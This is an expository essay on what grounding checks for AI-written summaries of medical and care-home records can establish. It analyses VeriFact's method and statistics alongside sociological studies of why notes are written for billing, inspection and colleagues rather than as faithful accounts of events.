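# What "supported by the record" can guarantee: grounding checks on care and case notes written for other purposes

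## What a grounding check tests and what it assumes

A grounding check tests whether given source documents support each statement in an AI system's output. In health and social care, the output is usually a summary or a draft letter, and the documents are the notes, forms and charts that staff have written about one person. The check only compares text with text, so a statement in a summary that a patient is allergic to penicillin passes if a nurse wrote the same thing on admission, whether or not the patient would in fact react to the drug.

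Hospitals and software makers want such checks because language models sometimes invent things, and comparing the output with the file catches many of the inventions. But staff write notes with payers, inspectors and possible lawsuits in mind as well as their colleagues, and often in a hurry, so a statement can match the file word for word and still describe something that never happened. This limit is easy to forget once the results appear on a screen as a percentage.

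### The file and the summary

A file is a collection of entries by people who may never have met. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about a grounding check of the same name, reproduces the contents page of one patient's file from a Boston hospital. It lists 44 entries from a little over two weeks: 14 by nurses, 14 by intensive-care physicians, and the rest scans, heart tracings, nutrition notes and a physiotherapy note. One physician note covers the history of the complaint, past illnesses, smoking, drug use, a recent spell in jail, medications, allergies and vital signs. The 14 physician notes have only six different timestamps, with as many as three notes stamped to the same minute, which suggests that some are successive versions of one note.

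The file of a care-home resident or a social-work client has different contents but a similar structure. It includes a care plan, daily notes, incident forms, entries about doctors' visits and calls with the family, and charts on which staff record turning, fluids and meals.

Few people have time to read a patient's full record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that notes have grown 60% longer in a decade and that physicians spend more than five minutes reviewing a single patient's chart. Epic, which supplies hospital record software, has therefore built in a summarising tool. In the VeriFact dataset, the median patient had 25 notes of around 375 words each, or roughly 9,000 words in total, and the AI-written summary of the hospital stay had a median length of 164 words.

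Somebody then has to check the summary, and doing that by hand uses up the time the summary saved. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), on AI-written discharge summaries, treats expert review as the gold standard but too slow and expensive for routine use. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of AI judges in healthcare, describes an experiment in which a model graded each record summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. This is why using a second model to check the first one's work is appealing.

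### Two links

Two links connect a sentence in the summary to the event it describes, one from the summary to the record and one from the record to the event. Faithfulness, which concerns the first link, is agreement between an output and its source, whether or not the source is true. Record accuracy, which concerns the second link, is the share of recorded statements of a given kind that match what happened. It is measured separately for each kind of statement because the same file may be reliable about drug doses and unreliable about what happened during the night.

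A grounding check measures only faithfulness. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *ORBITAI*, for a system that answers questions about office work. Faithfulness is whether the available evidence supports a claim, correctness is whether the answer matches the expected one, and an answer can have either without the other. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) built an assistant that answers midwives' questions from clinical guidelines, chose the more faithful of two small models for safety, and found that such a model is "only as good as the chunk it receives". Unlike a night shift's notes, guidelines at least pass through committees before publication.

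In this invented example, an AI system summarises the file of a woman in a care home. According to the summary, her lungs were clear at the doctor's last visit, staff repositioned her every two hours overnight, she had no falls in October, and her daughter has disengaged from care planning. The file contains an entry for each statement. The doctor's visit note includes "lungs clear", the turning chart has initials at two-hour intervals through the night, and the monthly review includes "no falls". In the notes of the last care-plan meeting, a member of staff wrote that the daughter had disengaged.

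All four statements pass the check. They would also pass if the doctor had never put a stethoscope to her chest, or if one carer had initialled the whole turning chart at six in the morning. The statements differ in what it would take to find out whether they are true. The first reports an examination finding, and the second reports a repeated action by staff. "No falls" reports an absence, which is reliable only if someone would have noticed a fall and written it down. The statement about the daughter is someone's interpretation of her behaviour, and she might give a different account of it.

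### How VeriFact works

Chung and colleagues built VeriFact to check the "Brief Hospital Course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The design is useful to examine in detail because they published its prompts, data and errors.

The system first splits the summary into statements it can check one at a time. It can cut the text at sentence boundaries or have a language model (Llama 3.1 70B in the preprint) rewrite it as "atomic claims", simple sentences that each assert one thing. One six-sentence summary of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct became 30 atomic claims. The sentence about his septic shock became two claims, that he required drugs to raise his blood pressure because of worsening shock and that he was intubated for the same reason. Splitting a sentence this way matters because the notes may support one half and contradict the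 other.

Splitting a summary into claims introduces errors. The model took a summary that listed several tests and several negative findings together, and extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. Cutting the text into sentences instead leaves more units that cannot be judged true or false. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences from doctors' summaries were fragments, instructions, questions or statements too vague to judge, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, had several models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems and found large differences between the models. Gemini produced relevant and correct statements, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

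Next, every note in the patient's file is split the same way, and the results are stored in a database. The preprint calls statements from the summary "propositions", which need checking, and statements from the notes "facts", because "they represent known truths about the patient". The prompt for extracting facts allows a claim to be either factual or a hypothesis in the text, and instructs the model to take the text at face value. A doctor's working guess can therefore enter the database as a fact, alongside a laboratory result.

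The system then runs two searches of the database for facts relevant to each proposition. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together, and the other looks for shared words. A reranking model reads the proposition alongside each candidate fact and reorders the candidates by relevance. The system keeps the top 5, 10, 25 or 50, each with the type and usually the time of the note it came from. Hospital notes contain a lot of templated and copied text, so the system removes exact duplicates. Reworded duplicates remain and can look like independent corroboration.

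The number of facts retrieved mattered most. With reranking and facts in time order, agreement with clinicians on the AI-written summaries rose from 70.9% with five facts to 88.8% with fifty. A "fail" from this type of check may therefore mean only that the search missed the relevant part of the record.

Last, a language model compares each claim with the retrieved facts and gives it one of three labels. "Supported" means that the facts fully support the claim. "Not Supported" covers both contradiction and partial support. "Not Addressed" means that the file does not mention the matter. For the man with the infected bile duct, the model labelled 27 of the 30 claims Supported. It labelled the claim about intubation Not Supported, since the nurses had written that doctors intubated him for a procedure, and the claim that he had arrived vomiting Not Addressed. Grounding checks exist to catch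 errors like the one about intubation, where the summarising model presented one true event as the cause of another although nobody had recorded that connection.

The judge can make the same mistake. Chung and colleagues give an example in which it checked one proposition against the same seven facts in different orders. The proposition was that taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone had led to a patient's altered mental state. With the facts ranked by relevance, the judge returned Not Supported, because physicians had attributed the confusion to infection. With the facts in chronological order, it returned Supported and cited a nurse's note that the patient had taken Ambien instead of methadone, although the nurse had not recorded the pill's effect. "Supported" is thus a model's interpretation of the file, which can vary even when the entries are the same.

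Other designs turn a claim into a database query. To test whether a patient received a vasodilator, *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) searches the medication table for any drug that a medical reference lists as one. Human checkers often do something similar. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, evaluators who read that a patient was homeless looked for that information in the source documentation. None of these designs looks beyond the file for evidence about the patient.

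### How well the check agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had two summaries of the same stay, one written by a doctor at the time and a new one written by a language model. Splitting them both ways gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians, from a pool of 25, labelled each statement against the patient's notes without knowing whether it came from the doctor or the model. The majority label was final, and further clinicians adjudicated the 478 cases in which all three had chosen different labels. The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict.

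The version published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025 differs slightly from the preprint. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the dataset release that matches the journal version, contains 13,070 statements and adds judges from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the best agreement between the system and the clinicians' final labels rose from 92.7% in the preprint to 93.2%, while the best agreement between clinicians was 88.5% in both. The finer breakdown here comes from the preprint.

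| Statements | Clinicians with each other | The same, where any clinician chose Not Supported | VeriFact with final labels, three labels | VeriFact with final labels, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written summary, atomic claims | 88.5% | 34.0% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| AI-written summary, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Doctor's summary, atomic claims | 73.3% | 33.2% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
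| Doctor's summary, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

The last column merges Not Supported and Not Addressed into a single "fail".

VeriFact appears to perform at about the level of a clinician on AI-written summaries. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician, citing 92.7% against 88.5%, but the two figures measure different things. The 92.7% is VeriFact's score on whole sentences, where clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. The 88.5% is the clinicians' agreement on atomic claims, where VeriFact scored 88.8%. VeriFact's score also measures agreement with a majority vote, which averages out individual slips, while the clinicians' score measures agreement between two individuals, either of whom can make mistakes.

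Even that needs care, because most statements in those summaries pass. Ren shows the problem in a different grading task, in which physicians decided whether answers met certain criteria. A dummy judge that always answered "met" agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time and caught none of the failures. One real model agreed 88.7% of the time but caught only 44.6% of the failures.

How many statements passed in the VeriFact test? Chung and colleagues plot the shares as bars and do not print the numbers, but their tables allow an estimate. Beside raw agreement they report Gwet's AC1, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

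AC1 = (p − e) / (1 − e), with e = 2s(1 − s) when there are two labels.

Here p is the raw agreement and s is the share of statements labelled Supported, averaged over the system's labels and the clinicians' final labels. For one of the best configurations, on atomic claims from the doctors' summaries, p is 0.790 and AC1 is 0.61, so e is about 0.46 and s is about 0.64. (The equation has a second root below one half, but the clinicians' votes rule it out.) For the AI-written summaries, the same configuration has p = 0.893 and AC1 = 0.88, so s is about 0.94. Because the published figures are rounded, these values of s could be off by a few percentage points. Roughly a third of the doctors' statements therefore lacked full support in the file, compared with fewer than one in ten of the model's.

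With shares like these, a check that marked every statement Supported would have agreed with the clinicians on the AI-written summaries about as often as VeriFact did. VeriFact does catch real errors, such as the invented reason for intubation, but overall agreement is a poor measure of how many errors a check catches. Anyone judging a check needs to know what share of the failing statements it catches.

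Clinicians' judgments are a weak standard for failing statements. Among the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician marked Not Supported, agreement was between 31% and 34%. When three clinicians split two against one, one of the three pairs agrees, so a group made up entirely of such splits would score one third. Allowing for the 478 three-way splits, fewer than one in ten of these statements can have been marked Not Supported unanimously. Selecting statements this way itself lowers agreement, but agreement was still 66% to 89% among statements that at least one clinician marked Supported. Clinicians agree far more readily that a file supports a statement than that it falls short, partly because Not Supported covers both contradictions and missing details.

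The language models in these tests are well behind the best of late 2026. A stronger judge would probably read the notes better, but it would still have only the notes to go on.

### What the design takes for granted

VeriFact prompts its judge to treat the retrieved facts as "correct and the source of truth". Chung and colleagues acknowledge two limitations: the system assumes that whatever the record contains is true, and that the record is a complete account of the patient. If the record contains an error, the check can pass a false statement, and if the record omits something, the check can mark a true statement as unsupported.

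If the record is false, the check passes false statements. Chung and colleagues mention misdiagnosis, miscommunication and copied outdated text as known sources of error in health records. They add that a clinician may correct a mistake in a newer note while the older one stays in the file, where the search can still retrieve it as a fact. Suppose the care-home doctor wrote "lungs clear" on Monday and on Tuesday added that this was an error and that there had been crackles on the left side. Both entries would be in the database, and the verdict would depend on which one the search ranked higher and how the judge weighed the dates.

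If the record is incomplete, the check marks true statements as unsupported. The doctors' summaries are evidence of this. The doctors had talked to the patients and to colleagues at the bedside, and had read notes from other wards and outpatient clinics. MIMIC-III consists mainly of intensive-care notes, plus radiology and heart reports. The language model had only those documents to work from, so nearly everything it wrote could be traced to them. Chung and colleagues attribute the larger unsupported share in the doctors' summaries to this difference in knowledge. Part of the gap exists because the public dataset has missing pages, and a hospital running the check on its full records would see a smaller one. Some of the gap would remain, because staff do not write down every conversation.

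A simple score therefore favours the writer who knows less. The doctors' summaries had a median of 49 atomic claims and the model's had 28. Applying the estimated shares to those medians gives about 31 supported claims for a typical doctor's summary and 26 for a typical AI-written one. The doctor's summary had more claims that could be confirmed from the file, as well as more that could not, and scored a lower percentage.

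The same thing will happen when a person improves an AI draft. Chung and colleagues expect the system's agreement with clinicians to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as clinicians add what they know. In the care home, a carer might add to the summary that the resident cries out when staff turn her onto her left side. If nobody has charted that, the check will label the sentence Not Addressed, as it would an invention, even though it may be the only sentence in the summary that comes directly from someone who was in the room.

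### What the summary leaves out

Official guidance on AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into draft notes, requires more than support from a file. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such guidance, quotes a document that requires the clinician to confirm that the captured information is "true, accurate, and complete". A grounding check can't establish truth, for the reasons above, or completeness, for a more mechanical reason.

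The check splits the summary into statements and looks up each one in the record, so it never tests information that the summary omits. The score is the share of the summary's statements that the record supports. A summary consisting only of "the patient was a 77-year-old male" would score 100%. A developer who tunes a summarising system to raise this score will tend to get shorter and safer summaries, because omitting doubtful statements raises the score even when important ones are also left out, which carries no penalty.

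Doctors also complain about omissions. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried Epic's summarising tool on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. When Kahl and colleagues sorted the comments by theme, praise was the most common, with 71 instances, followed by missing information, with 46. Only 5 instances concerned invented or wrong information. One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was recorded in one of the notes the tool had summarised. One of the five errors was a summary that listed a heart valve's narrowing as moderate when a cardiologist had called it severe. A grounding check that compares the summary with the cardiologist's note should catch the valve error, but it can't catch the missing transplant assessment because it only checks statements that appear in the summary.

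These are counts of voluntary comments by ten people, not error rates. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output together, so it sometimes could not read all the notes. The physicians made 27 remarks about such technical limits. Newer models can take in far longer files, which removes that cause, but the need to choose what to leave out remains, and in the transplant case the tool had the relevant note. The count may even understate omissions, since, as Kahl and colleagues point out, missing information is harder to notice than an invention. A reader has to know the file to find a gap but can doubt an invented sentence because it looks strange.

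Other measurements show a similar tendency. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, examined 450 AI-written clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Kahl and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 100 AI-written emergency department summaries, 47% of which left out clinically relevant information.

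A separate test can cover part of the gap. In Ren, a physician lists the facts that a good answer must contain, and the answer's "key-fact recall" is the share of them it conveys. Applying this method to files requires somebody to decide what matters for each person, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Reversing the grounding check, by asking which facts in the database are missing from the summary, still requires that decision, because any good summary leaves out nearly all of the file.

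Key-fact recall also covers only what somebody wrote down. Suppose the care-home file shows that the resident has lost four kilograms since August, and the summary does not mention it. The grounding check would still report four out of four statements supported, but a careful reader of the file could find the omission. If she also slipped from her chair on 19 October and a carer helped her up without filling in a form, no comparison between the summary and the file, in either direction, would show that the summary leaves this out.

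## Establishing whom the notes were written for

A carer may help a resident up after a slip from a chair and not fill in an incident form. She may have forgotten, been called to another resident, or thought that a slip was not a fall. She may also have known that a form in that home leads to a call to the family, a review by the manager, and perhaps a question from an inspector. Anyone who knows which explanation is usual there can judge how far to trust "no falls" in the monthly review. Before using an entry as evidence, some sociologists who studied files in the 1960s asked what its writer had needed it for and whom the writer expected to read it.

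### Two readings of a clinic folder

Harold Garfinkel and his research assistant Egon Bittner came to the problem when their data collection went badly. They wanted to know what criteria a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the UCLA Medical Center used to choose which applicants to treat. The clinic kept a folder on each applicant, with the application form and whatever staff had written about their dealings with the case. Garfinkel and Bittner planned to extract the facts from these folders and look for patterns. Even simple details about the patients were hard to find, but the gaps did not bother the clinic's staff. Stephan Wolff and Heiko Hausendorf revisit the episode in Bergmann and Meyer's German collection *Ethnomethodologie reloaded*, where Wolff doubts that such experienced researchers were really surprised.

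In their 1967 chapter, "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", Garfinkel and Bittner tried to explain why clinic records had gaps. They reasoned that if a working clinic kept producing incomplete folders, the gaps probably suited its work in some way. Staff had to spend time on information whose later use nobody could predict. They were also reporting on themselves to readers who might later use the report against them.

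The chapter distinguishes two ways of reading a folder. In an actuarial reading, the folder describes what happened in standard terms that any trained stranger can tabulate. Garfinkel and Bittner's example is a record of instalment payments, from which anyone who knows the notation can work out what a customer has paid and still owes. In a contractual reading, the folder is evidence, ready in case somebody asks, that the clinic met its medical and legal obligations to the patient. Staff put the folders together mainly for contractual use, which took priority when the two uses competed, but the researchers were using them to answer an actuarial question.

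Contractual documents are hard for outsiders to read. Garfinkel and Bittner compare the entries to remarks in a conversation between people who have never met but understand each other's hints because they already know what the conversation could be about. A reader needs to know how patients usually pass through the clinic, when staff write such notes and who is likely to see them. The folder supplies much less of this knowledge than the reader needs.

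A grounding check gives every entry an actuarial reading, treating it as a record of what happened. VeriFact's instruction to take the notes at face value is a clear example. Suppose a care-home file contains the sentence "Risks of bed rails discussed with family, who understand". The writer may have mainly wanted to show that the home had done its duty before fitting the rails. If a summariser turns the sentence into a claim that the family understands the risks, the check passes it.

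Garfinkel and Bittner's chapter is limited as evidence because, as Hausendorf points out, it quotes no entries from the folders, so readers cannot test the two readings against the material. It also does not count false entries. It gives a reason to expect certain gaps and slants, but does not show how large they are.

In *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency*, Zimmerman (1969) describes watching staff at an American welfare office build case files. Receptionists entered everyone who came to the counter in a ledger, with the date, the time and what the office did about them. They kept the ledger in case an appeal panel, the state welfare department or the press later asked whether they had treated a particular person properly. Colleagues accepted the entries as facts because any receptionist following the routine would have made the same ones, which is also roughly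 why courts trust routine records.

The caseworkers who handled a case before the decision had a stricter rule. They had to treat an applicant's story as a set of unproven claims until documents backed it. One applicant who could not find her citizenship papers said that she had once copied her birthdate onto a piece of paper and handed it over as proof of age. The caseworkers laughed when they heard about it. But when an applicant said something that made her ineligible, they accepted it without corroboration, because they assumed that nobody lies against her own interests. The resulting file holds statements with very different backing. "She is 67" may rest on a birth certificate, while "she has savings" may rest on one remark by someone who misunderstood the question. A grounding check marks both as supported if both are in the file.

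### Short notes for colleagues

Brief notes can serve the people who use a file. Heath (1982), in *Preserving the consultation*, studied general practitioners' record cards, and Heath and Luff (2000), in *Documents and professional practice*, returned to the subject after computers had arrived. The 2000 paper's subtitle, "'bad' organisational reasons for 'good' clinical records", reverses Garfinkel and Bittner's phrase.

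A doctor writing for other doctors can leave out whatever those readers will infer. Suppose that on 3 March a doctor writes "sore throat" and names an antibiotic, and on 10 March writes "no better" and names a different one. The second entry doesn't name an illness, but any colleague will take it to refer to the sore throat. Heath, Luff and Sanchez Svensson (2003), in *Technology and medical practice*, describe how doctors use such notes during a visit. Doctors glance at the last entry before the consultation starts and fit their opening question to it. They write or type while the patient is talking, and patients hold back a request until the typing stops. Entries therefore have to be quick to write and quick to take in at the next visit.

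The designers of computer systems wanted fuller entries under fixed headings, but many doctors went on keeping paper notes beside the computer. According to Wolff's summary of Heath and Luff, staff typically resist such systems and often boycott them, because the new formats no longer support the ways they read and write. Heath and Luff open with a passage from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on why general rules made in advance cannot settle every case. The people who make the rules, like the designers of forms, do not know all the facts to come.

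When notes are terse, a strict judge in a grounding check will mark "the doctor changed the antibiotic because the throat infection persisted" as Not Addressed, even though every doctor in the practice would read that in the notes. A judge that fills in what the notes leave out will pass that sentence, but it will also pass sentences like the one about Ambien, where VeriFact supplied a cause that the nurse had not recorded. Adjusting the judge's strictness can't remove both errors, because telling these sentences apart requires knowing how the practice writes its notes.

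The case for brevity holds only for readers who share the regular staff's habits. A note that is adequate for those staff may mislead an agency carer on her first night in a home, because she does not share them.

### How the record shapes the patient and the clinic

Berg and Bowker (1996), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, argue that a record helps to produce the patient and the clinic that it describes. Their main example is the file of Mr. Wood, a cancer patient in a Dutch university hospital. His temperature chart has a column for every eight hours, so nurses take his temperature every eight hours, and his days and nights come to follow that schedule. When the curve peaks, a doctor starts an antibiotic, then checks the same curve to see whether the drug is working. Likewise, care home staff follow the empty boxes on a turning chart to turn a resident every two hours, and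 fill in the boxes to report that they did.

Staff usually enter something when a form has a box to fill. Berg and Bowker report that when a patient has been in hospital for several days, nurses may skip the blood pressure measurement and copy yesterday's figure into today's column. Junior doctors often ask a nurse what to prescribe but fill in the order form as though the decision were their own. After an evening's argument over antibiotics, the progress notes record only that someone started two of them and leave out the doubts. Berg and Bowker warn against calling any of this lying or a cover-up. These are ordinary ways of getting through the work, and together they produce a tidy story of symptom, diagnosis, treatment and outcome.

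Doctors had blank pages to write on, while the nurses, who spent far more time with the patient, mostly filled in numbers. Hospitals often destroyed the nurses' notes as soon as the patient left. Nurses at the University of Iowa responded with a standard list of nursing actions, so that their work would show up in hospital computers. At one of the project's meetings, someone used the list to justify a new post, calculating that 63 minutes of teaching and care for each of 620 new patients a year comes to 651 hours, or about a third of a full-time job. According to Berg and Bowker, the nurses did not believe that such entries captured their work, but had to write them as if they did or risk being left out of the record.

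Outside bodies also shape the boxes. Koopman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *When data drive health*, trace much of what clinics record to outside requirements, chiefly those of health insurance. Ginsberg, a psychologist who cites Garfinkel, calls distorted records short-sighted adaptations to such demands, and wants payers and accrediting bodies to foresee the effects of their requirements.

Entries in the same file can contradict each other. Berg and Bowker describe a physical examination that finds the lungs "clean" while an X-ray shows them "massively infiltrated". The examination note would support a summary stating that the lungs were clear, so a grounding check would also have to include the X-ray to detect the conflict. The doctor may have copied last week's examination without listening again, or may have listened and heard nothing wrong because a stethoscope can miss what an X-ray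 shows.

### Moving notes to another use

Computers made it easy to use notes in ways their writers had not thought of. In response, van der Lei (1991) proposed a rule in *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records*: "data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected". He added that data should not be used at all if no purpose was defined beforehand. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid most research on patient files, and probably AI summaries of them.

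The rule is hard to apply because most notes have several purposes. A carer writes the daily notes for the next shift, knowing that an inspector may read them and that they may be used in a complaint. Whether a summary for a hospital doctor counts as one of these purposes or a new one depends on how broadly one describes what the carer was doing. Scott, de Keizer and Georgiou (2019), in *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, note that the rule is a norm and that others have questioned whether it still holds. It cannot be used to predict how far wrong a given reuse will go.

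In "The contextual nature of medical information" (1999), Marc Berg and Els Goorman replace the prohibition with a law about the work that reuse requires. The more different settings information has to be usable in, the more work someone must do to detach it from the setting that produced it. They also ask who does this work and who benefits.

For example, the day staff in one home know that "settled night" means a particular resident called out only twice. A hospital doctor who reads the same words in a summary will think she slept. For the entry to be clear to the doctor, the carer would have to write down how often the resident called out and what is usual for her, at the end of a night shift, for someone the carer will never meet. Otherwise someone at the hospital has to telephone the home.

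An AI summary easily carries a note's words to new readers, but it does not explain what those words meant to the original ones. A grounding check does not explain this either, since it only establishes that the summary reproduces "settled night" unaltered. VeriFact gives its judge the note types, which preserve a little of the setting, but the label "nursing note" does not explain what "settled" means on that corridor.

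### Can a note be inaccurate?

If a note is written to defend against complaints, hint something to a colleague and help carry out treatment, one might conclude that it is not a description and so cannot be inaccurate, only late, missing or unacceptable to its reader. A grounding check would then be no worse for leaving out events, because the notes would never have been about them.

Few sociologists put it so bluntly, but Berg and Bowker come close. They write that in the legal record, whether the story is true is not the primary issue, and that registering something in a sense makes it so. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’*, reports a decade of attacks on archivists' older view that records are impartial because people make them in the course of acting, without posterity in mind.

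For one group of entries the strong reading is correct. A doctor who writes an order for antibiotics thereby orders them. "Turn every two hours" in a care plan is an instruction, and nobody can catch it out by watching the night shift. Here the file is itself the event, so if the check correctly finds that the file supports "the doctor ordered antibiotics", the statement is true. (It may still mislead about who made the decision, as with the junior doctors and the nurses.)

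The strong reading fails for most other entries, as its supporters' own examples show. Berg and Bowker describe a nurse copying yesterday's blood pressure, which makes sense only if measuring differs from not measuring. They also cite a 1970 study from Stockholm in which autopsies showed that many recorded causes of death were wrong, and add that an autopsy is an interpretation too. That is true, but an autopsy is based on examining the inside of the body, and it can overturn the death certificate.

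A note's contractual use also depends on its being a description. A completed turning chart protects the home against a complaint because the inspector takes it to mean that staff turned the resident. Similarly, the receptionists at the welfare office Zimmerman studied kept their ledger because others would accept it as fact. A false entry also has practical effects, however sociologists interpret the notes. If staff record yesterday's blood pressure as today's, a doctor may give the wrong dose.

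Raffel's thesis on hospital records, *Records as Phenomena*, raises a more careful form of the doubt. He argues that people who use records compare them with events without explaining what connects the two. On his analysis, the connection is observation, and a record counts as factual if the observer was present and did not affect what happened. A nurse reading a thermometer meets that condition fairly well, but a carer charting her own work does not, because she is recording what she did herself. Raffel also found that hospital administrators, who had not been in the room, checked whether records were complete but not whether they were accurate. A grounding check has no access to the events either, so anyone who installs one should be wary of substituting completeness for accuracy.

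Before calling an entry inaccurate, a checker has to establish what it meant to its intended reader. For example, "settled night" is accurate even when a resident called out twice, if the day staff understood the phrase to cover a night like that.

### Five kinds of entry

The table sorts entries into five kinds by what could show them to be wrong, with examples from the care-home file. Most of the table's checks require independent observation, meaning evidence of an event that does not come from the person who wrote the note.

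| Kind of entry | Example | What could check it against events |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | A weight four kilograms below August's | A repeat measurement soon afterwards, or data stored by the device |
| Act said to have been done | Initials on the turning chart every two hours | A recording, a bed sensor or an observer in the room |
| Reported speech | "Daughter says she can't come on weekdays" | A recording or the daughter's own account |
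| Judgment | "Daughter has disengaged from care planning" | No single event; attendance lists and call logs can test the facts behind it |
| Text supplied to meet a requirement | "No falls", in a review form that staff cannot submit with the box empty | Whatever would check the event the words appear to report |

Measured values are the easiest to check, but a number can look more exact than it is. Berg and Bowker note that intensive-care staff measure a patient's fluids to the millilitre and then add a far less precise guess for sweat. A recorded weight loss of four kilograms may also come from weighing the patient on two different sets of scales.

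Whether an act took place can be checked in principle but rarely in practice, because most acts leave no trace. For example, a resident's condition at breakfast doesn't show whether anyone turned her in bed at 2 a.m. Unbroken skin is weak evidence that someone did, since one missed turn seldom causes a sore.

Reported speech, such as a note that the daughter "says she can't come", contains two claims, that she said it and that it is true. A recording of the call would settle only the first. Summaries tend to merge the two by writing that she "is unable to come", and a check should treat that change as an error even though the words are nearly the same.

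A judgment can often be tested by checking whether the facts behind it are true and whether another competent person would draw the same conclusion from them. If the daughter missed one meeting because nobody told her the date, a reader can reject "disengaged" without having to define the word. Some judgments can also be checked against a later event, as a diagnosis can be at an operation or autopsy. Many entries combine different kinds of claim. "Lungs clear" implies that the doctor listened and gives a judgment about what the doctor heard. Splitting a summary into atomic claims does not separate the two, because the act of listening is only implied.

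Text supplied to meet a requirement can look like any of the other four kinds. What marks it is its origin: the form, or the fear of leaving a gap, would have produced the same words whatever had happened. Such text may well be true. It is just poor evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how poor. Suppose that in four months out of five the resident has no fall, and that staff always enter "no falls" for those months. If they also enter it for nine out of ten months in which she did fall, the probability that a month marked "no falls" was free of falls is

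0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82,

barely above the 0.80 that one would have guessed without opening the file. If staff enter "no falls" for only one in ten of the months with a fall, the same calculation gives 0.98. The numbers are invented, but the words in the file are identical in both homes and so is the verdict of the check.

### Questions to ask of an entry

The reader of a file seldom knows figures like these. To help estimate them, the reader can ask who wrote the entry, whom it was written for, what happened if such an entry was missing, and who could contradict it.

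The person named on an entry is not always the one who saw or did what it records. One carer may initial for two, and a template or an earlier note may have supplied the wording. Staff in the building can usually explain how a particular chart gets filled in, so a developer who has only the exported text should ask them before building the check.

A note's style often shows whom it was written for, and the same carer may write for different readers on one night. Shorthand and first names suggest that the intended reader was a colleague on the next shift. Full sentences that echo the wording of a regulation suggest an inspector or a lawyer, and notes written this way are more likely to record that staff followed the procedure than to describe how the resident was.

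The consequences of making or omitting an entry suggest which way the record is likely to be wrong. If staff are reminded or reprimanded when they leave a box empty, as on the turning chart, the record is likely to include things that did not happen. If making an entry creates extra work, as with an incident form, some events are likely to go unrecorded. The same home can therefore over-record turns and under-record falls.

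An entry deserves more trust if someone who was there was able to dispute it and had the chance to. It also deserves more trust if it counts against its writer. A carer trying to look good would not invent "found on floor, call bell out of reach". The welfare office's version of this rule needs more caution, because an applicant may not know that a statement is damaging. The only witness to an entry in the turning chart may be the resident, who was half asleep and may have dementia. The daughter could easily contradict the entry about her, but she has probably never seen it.

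## Finding entries produced by payment rules and lack of time

In the United States, a doctor's fee for seeing a patient depends on the level of the visit, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. From the mid-1990s until the early 2020s, the level depended largely on how much the doctor had written down. This gave doctors a reason to record questions and examinations that the patient's problem did not call for, and software let them do it with a click. Lack of time has a similar effect, because copying yesterday's entry is quicker than writing a new one. A few researchers have measured how far such notes differ from what happened by putting an observer or a hidden recorder in the room.

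### How the note came to set the fee

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays doctors according to published rules. Under the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services*, the history, examination and medical decision making in a note set the level of most visits. The fullest type of history included a complete "review of systems", a series of questions about symptoms in 14 body systems. According to the *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the programme, a complete review covers at least ten of these systems. The doctor has to write out the positive and relevant negative answers, but can cover the rest with a statement that all other systems are negative.

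Examinations were counted in a similar way. The *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* describes a full general examination as covering eight or more organ systems under the 1995 rules, or nine systems or body areas under the alternative 1997 rules, with at least two items documented for each. Specialists had their own forms. ACC's *1997 guidelines*, a page from the American College of Cardiology, lists the items of a heart examination in boxes. Doctors had to document every item in the boxes with a shaded border and at least one item in each of the others.

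In CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995), Medicare's administrators and the American Medical Association told doctors that they did not have to use these guidelines, but that reviewers would use them after payment to help verify that a doctor had provided the services.

Such a payment review is a grounding check, with a bill in place of a summary. The 1995 guidelines use the same word, saying that the record should "support" the codes on the bill. The reviewer compares the bill with the note and, like VeriFact's judge, cannot observe the visit. A doctor could lose money by failing to record an ear exam, but would pass the review after recording one that never happened. CMS's guide covers the first case: "If it is not documented, it has not been done." A grounding check relies on the converse, that staff did whatever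 they documented, and the payment rules gave doctors a reason to document things they had not done. CMS did tell doctors not to choose a billing level by the volume of the note, and to bill only for care that the patient needed.

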